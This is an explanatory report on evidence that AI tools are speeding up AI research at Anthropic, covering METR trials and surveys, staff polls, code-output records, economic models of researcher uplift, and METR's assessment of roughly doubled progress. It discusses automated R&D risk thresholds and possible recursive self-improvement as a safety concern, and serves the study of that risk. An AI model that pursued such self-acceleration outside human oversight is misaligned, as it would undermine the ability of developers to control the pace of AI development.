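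In November 2026, METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* gave every participant AI and randomly assigned which model they used, so nobody had reason to refuse to take part. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This task is much closer to AI research than fixing bugs is. However, the pilot compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. It also counts hours of human work, which an agent can reduce without finishing the job any earlier.

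### METR's survey of technical workers

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, so they avoid the problem of refusals. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

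Gains in speed and value differ because people take on less valuable tasks once AI makes them quick, like the elaborate sanity check that Kwa describes. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) use a simple model to show that the gain in value lies between the speedup on the tasks people would do without AI and the higher speedup on the tasks they do with it. People who are asked how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI will therefore tend to overstate how much more useful they have become.

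Time savings on individual tasks also have a smaller effect on total output when those tasks are only part of the work. In an example, METR (2026) uses an estimate that Claude cuts the time for a task by 80%, a fivefold speedup. If the affected tasks have a weight of 0.11 in total output, output rises by only about 17%. METR suspects even this is too high, because people may bring Claude the questions where it saves the most time.

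Two of METR's value questions come close to separating speed from headcount. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI, and how many copies of themselves, also without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. These resemble Greenblatt's serial and parallel scales. If adding people causes coordination losses, the number of copies should be larger than the number of months, but METR found no clear sign of this. Perhaps the losses are small when a team adds only one or two people, or perhaps respondents did not think about coordination. Either way, the answers do not provide an estimate of the parallelization penalty.

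There are several reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and many other participants came from its staff's own networks. METR's employees, who know the 2025 trial best, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

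Respondents also estimated past and future gains, with medians of 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. March 2025 falls within METR's original trial, which measured a slowdown. The survey covered other people and other kinds of work, so both results can be right, but respondents may also have remembered the older tools as more helpful than they were.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

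In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive as a result. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. These averages are approximate because the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offered answers in bands such as "20–40% more done in the same time".

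Most of this gain seems to be in the amount of work done. For nearly every type of task, respondents reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. They estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work that Claude helped with. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to test different ideas, and compared this to having a million horses instead of a faster car. The survey does not measure gains from this kind of parallel labour separately from gains in speed.

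Anthropic argues that the results of METR's 2025 trial may not apply to Anthropic's own staff, because they have learned not to give Claude the kinds of work where AI slowed METR's developers. But those developers could also choose not to use AI when it didn't help. They used it in about five-sixths of the AI-allowed tasks that Becker and colleagues checked on video, although a few said that being in an experiment had made them use it too much.

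The best-known figure comes from the April 2026 system card, or technical report, for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic asked technical staff how many times more productive they were with the model than without AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four. METR describes this survey as a Slack poll of 130 people. Kwa cites a median of four from a March 2026 Anthropic survey, which may be the same one.

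In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt mainly objects that Anthropic did not publish the survey question. Staff may have meant a fourfold uplift on his serial scale, or that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI. The second claim is much weaker if many of those tasks are only worth doing with AI. METR guesses that Anthropic's respondents tend to answer in the second sense.

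Greenblatt estimates that the true serial figure is about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would also choose a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. He has low confidence in these guesses, which are not based on measurements. If he were convinced that the serial figure was 4, he would shorten his median forecast for the automation of coding from four years to about 1.3 years.

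Anthropic estimates that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than its staff reported. Greenblatt thinks a serial speedup of about fivefold would be enough. Part of the disagreement may disappear if the survey did not measure serial speed. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor as METR's developers in 2025, the fourfold gain they reported would actually be about 2.7-fold, but there is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people with much better tools.

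METR's most detailed criticisms concern an earlier survey, in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* raises these problems:

- The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, which could mean 49% or practically zero.
- The introduction told staff that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether it could rule out a dangerous level of capability.
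- Anthropic sent follow-up messages only to the five people whose answers implied a higher risk, which may have put pressure on them to revise their answers.
- Sixteen people are too few.

METR adds in its summary that Anthropic also recorded a "no" for one person who never directly answered the question. These flaws would make AI look less capable, whereas questions about speed tend to make it look more useful. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based its conclusion on other evidence. For future surveys of research acceleration, it recommends asking about value instead of speed, and giving priority to managers or people who study productivity rather than to individual engineers and researchers.

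### From individual speed to a team's output

An accurate measure of one person's coding speed would still leave out much of what a research team does. METR's first two trials covered only programming tasks. In 2025, Anthropic's staff reported the smallest gains from AI on design and planning, which they mostly did themselves.

At ordinary software companies, other work can limit the gains from faster coding. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the firms' software output did not rise in proportion. After firms adopted agents, colleagues took longer to review each other's code, wrote more comments and sent more code back for changes. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* also describes a study in which developers using AI wrote much more code, but their software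 releases did not increase as much. AI labs also need to review code, and many of their projects have to wait for experiments to run.

None of these trials and surveys varied team size. In METR's first two trials, each developer worked through their own list of tasks, so the results don't measure how often a larger group would have solved the same problem twice.

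## Records from inside Anthropic: code output and the pace of model improvement

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports internal records of code output across the whole company over several years. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Merging means adding a finished change to the company's shared codebase. The rate was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, once Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of merged code.

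Anthropic warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The figure also does not distinguish faster work from more workers. An engineer who merges eight times as much code may be finishing each change in an eighth of the time, or may be supervising eight agents that each work at a person's speed.

### From code output to researcher uplift

Kwa puts the eightfold figure into his baseline Cobb-Douglas model, in which code took half of a researcher's time. If AI tools help only with code, uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI also makes the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, uplift rises to 3.2.

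The Cobb-Douglas model fixes the elasticity of substitution σ at 1. Here σ describes how well code can replace a researcher's other work, such as thinking and writing, and has nothing to do with compute. Kwa tries other values and finds that the answer hardly moves:

| σ between code and other work | Implied gain in coding speed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
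| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers soon have all the code they can use and move their time elsewhere. An eightfold rise in code output then requires an enormous gain in coding speed, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time on it, so a modest gain in coding speed is enough to explain the eightfold rise. The two effects cancel almost exactly when output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to the eightfold rise.

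The share of time spent on code affects the uplift much more than σ does. Kwa is substantially uncertain about his 50% figure for this share but keeps it fixed for simplicity. His formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if the share is 30% and 4.3 if it is 70%.

Uplift could also be lower because AI-written code may be longer than human code that does the same job. In the simple model, uplift drops below 2 if the AI-written code is more than twice as long. METR's 2025 trial gives a rough estimate of the difference. Among the ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI, finished changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when AI was allowed. Kwa takes a central value of 1.83, which reduces the eightfold rise in output per person to 4.4-fold. He combines this with a model in which AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, and gets an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. He doubts that wordiness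 explains much more than this, because output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters.

Some of the new code may also be of little use. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened. The fixes were useful but evidently not worth four years of an engineer's time, so counting them as four years of work would overstate the gain. Researchers may also write more code than their projects need because coding with AI is fun.

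Kwa's central estimate after these discounts is about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree with him. His estimate is well below the fourfold median in Anthropic's March staff poll. Anthropic now says the poll concerned output on projects that staff would have pursued anyway, and it also expects that the true figure in March was somewhat lower than four.

### Why overall progress had not doubled

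In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. It added that the gains were mostly in engineering execution, not research judgment.

Anthropic's tests illustrate the difference between execution and judgment. To test execution, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make that code run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. To test judgment, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. This result is much weaker than the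 one for execution because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people chose badly.

An uplift above 2 can still leave overall progress well short of twice as fast. Kwa puts his uplift of 2.8 into Greenblatt's formula and finds that algorithmic progress becomes 1.77 times as fast. Overall progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast under Greenblatt's weights for algorithms and training runs. First-quarter code output is a fairer basis than second-quarter output for a statement made in April. It was 5.8 times the old level, which implies an uplift of 2.4 and an overall speedup of about 1.4.

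Anthropic's later statements put the speedup closer to a doubling. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast, and that it had become less confident of this because its tests were getting too easy. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version of the same risk report with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, though it found a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

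### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR reviewed the August risk report as part of a larger investigation. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team had scores for models that Anthropic never released, but did not test those models itself.

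Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. The public part of the evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimate of its acceleration depends on how METR analyses the scores:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
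|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
| The team's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

Brinsa explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is more worrying, because METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. A capability index has no natural unit. If the hardest test questions are closer together in difficulty than the analyst assumes, the index overstates the improvement of a model that solves many more of them.

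Anthropic's relatively slow stretch before late 2025 also makes the later increase look larger. This may partly explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, since OpenAI's models had already sped up in 2024, which raises the earlier pace. On the other hand, the unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump at Mythos Preview. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) All of this evidence comes from one lab.

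METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It could check this against Anthropic's training compute figures for each domain, which Mowshowitz lists among the data METR received. Kaplan's later statement about the training compute of most 2026 Claude models also supports this conclusion. An outside analysis of Mythos Preview, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, had suggested that the model's jump came partly from its size and might therefore be temporary.

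METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI tools Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace. The tools would therefore make overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is not far from what Anthropic said in August.

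Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, so readers have to take the 80% figure on trust more than the 1.9 figure.

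### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Researchers must have gained far more than a factor of two if their work alone doubled the pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much. She is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her argument has three steps:

1. To double overall progress without faster growth in training runs, algorithmic progress would have to become roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
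2. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the labour exponent is 0.5, and labour has to rise by the square of the gain, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic can't hire at an ever faster rate, so AI has to add more and more labour just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, the uplift needed is perhaps tenfold.

Cotra calls the final number very uncertain. The second step is especially sensitive to the exponent. Making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast takes 3.7 times as much labour with an exponent of 0.7, but 21 times as much with an exponent of 0.3. Greenblatt considers both exponents possible. The final number is also lower if AI caused only part of the acceleration. With METR's 80%, Greenblatt's formula gives an immediate uplift of about 3.5, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

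Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises another possibility, that some of the recent speedup happened because progress became easier, for example through reinforcement learning. The more this contributed, the less extra labour is needed to explain the speedup. Cotra finds support for her tenfold figure in informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model gave them an uplift of about 12 times. But METR treated these polls, which staff answered with emoji reactions, as very loose evidence.

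Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research as much by hiring any number of people. Greenblatt and Lifland assume parallelization penalties that lead to nearly the same conclusion, since a company of 800 would have to grow to about 200,000 to match its original staff working ten times as fast. But these penalties are guesses, and Cotra's inference does not test them. Her formula measures labour in units of serial speed, so it would give "ten times faster" even if the gain came from doing more things at once.

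Staff accounts suggest that AI has acted partly like faster researchers and partly like more researchers. Brinsa relays one researcher's account to METR that coding up a single idea once took a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that staff now try far more ideas with AI. Faster coding speeds up one step of the work. Trying more ideas is closer to what a larger team would do, and each experiment still takes as long to run. Anthropic describes its people as "both moving faster and covering a broader surface". A researcher in Cotra's bubble would also think and judge ten times faster, but in April Anthropic saw little speedup in research judgment.

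In an experiment Anthropic published in April, Claude-based agents worked in parallel on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, sharing their findings as they went. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Because Anthropic compared many agents with two people, the experiment doesn't show how much of the agents' advantage came from their number and how much from their speed or skill.

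Another researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in Anthropic's acceleration. This is one person's opinion, but it conflicts with Cotra's assumption that the human workforce has kept growing at roughly its old rate. METR saw Anthropic's staffing data and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

### The dispute over experiment compute

METR's finding on training compute does not show whether Anthropic also used much more compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that it probably did, because extra ideas gave it an incentive to run extra experiments. He uses Greenblatt's formula and assumes that experiment compute rises in proportion to AI uplift. If both rise by a factor K, algorithmic progress becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration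 to AI and 36% to experiment compute, leaving 20% for other causes.

Tadepalli infers the growth in compute from Anthropic's incentives, but Davidson writes that compute growth has not accelerated and only labour growth has, though he gives no figures for Anthropic's experiments. A lab would also raise compute in full proportion to the uplift only if more were available at the same cost. New chips take time to arrive. Taking chips from customers reduces revenue, and taking them from training runs makes models worse. If experiment compute rose only with the square root of the uplift, AI's share would be 57%. If it rose no faster than before, the share would stay at 80%. With fully proportional compute growth, a labour exponent of 0.3 would reduce AI's share to 24%, and one of 0.7 would raise it to 56%.

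Part of the disagreement is about whether to credit AI with the effect of the extra compute, which Anthropic may have bought only because AI had made its researchers more productive. An estimate of how fast Anthropic would progress without AI tools should credit AI with that effect, but an estimate of what extra labour achieves by itself should leave it out and will therefore be smaller.

The answer also changes how much labour the doubling requires. On Greenblatt's assumptions, overall progress doubles if labour alone rises 5.3-fold, or if labour and experiment compute both rise 2.5-fold. The 2.5-fold figure equals Kwa's central estimate of researcher uplift, but his estimate is for the spring and METR's doubling is for October.

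Assuming that only labour sped up, Davidson also concludes that the strictest views of compute as a bottleneck must be wrong, because a lab could double its pace without extra compute. In the equally weighted formula from his earlier work, labour alone can make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast only if σ between labour and compute is above about 0.57. A speedup of that size would rule out a σ near zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, but not the 0.7 from manufacturing. Even this limited conclusion does not hold if Tadepalli is right about experiment compute.

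Anthropic has since begun to report how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It calls the first figures a snapshot, whereas Tadepalli and Davidson's disagreement is about growth over the past year.
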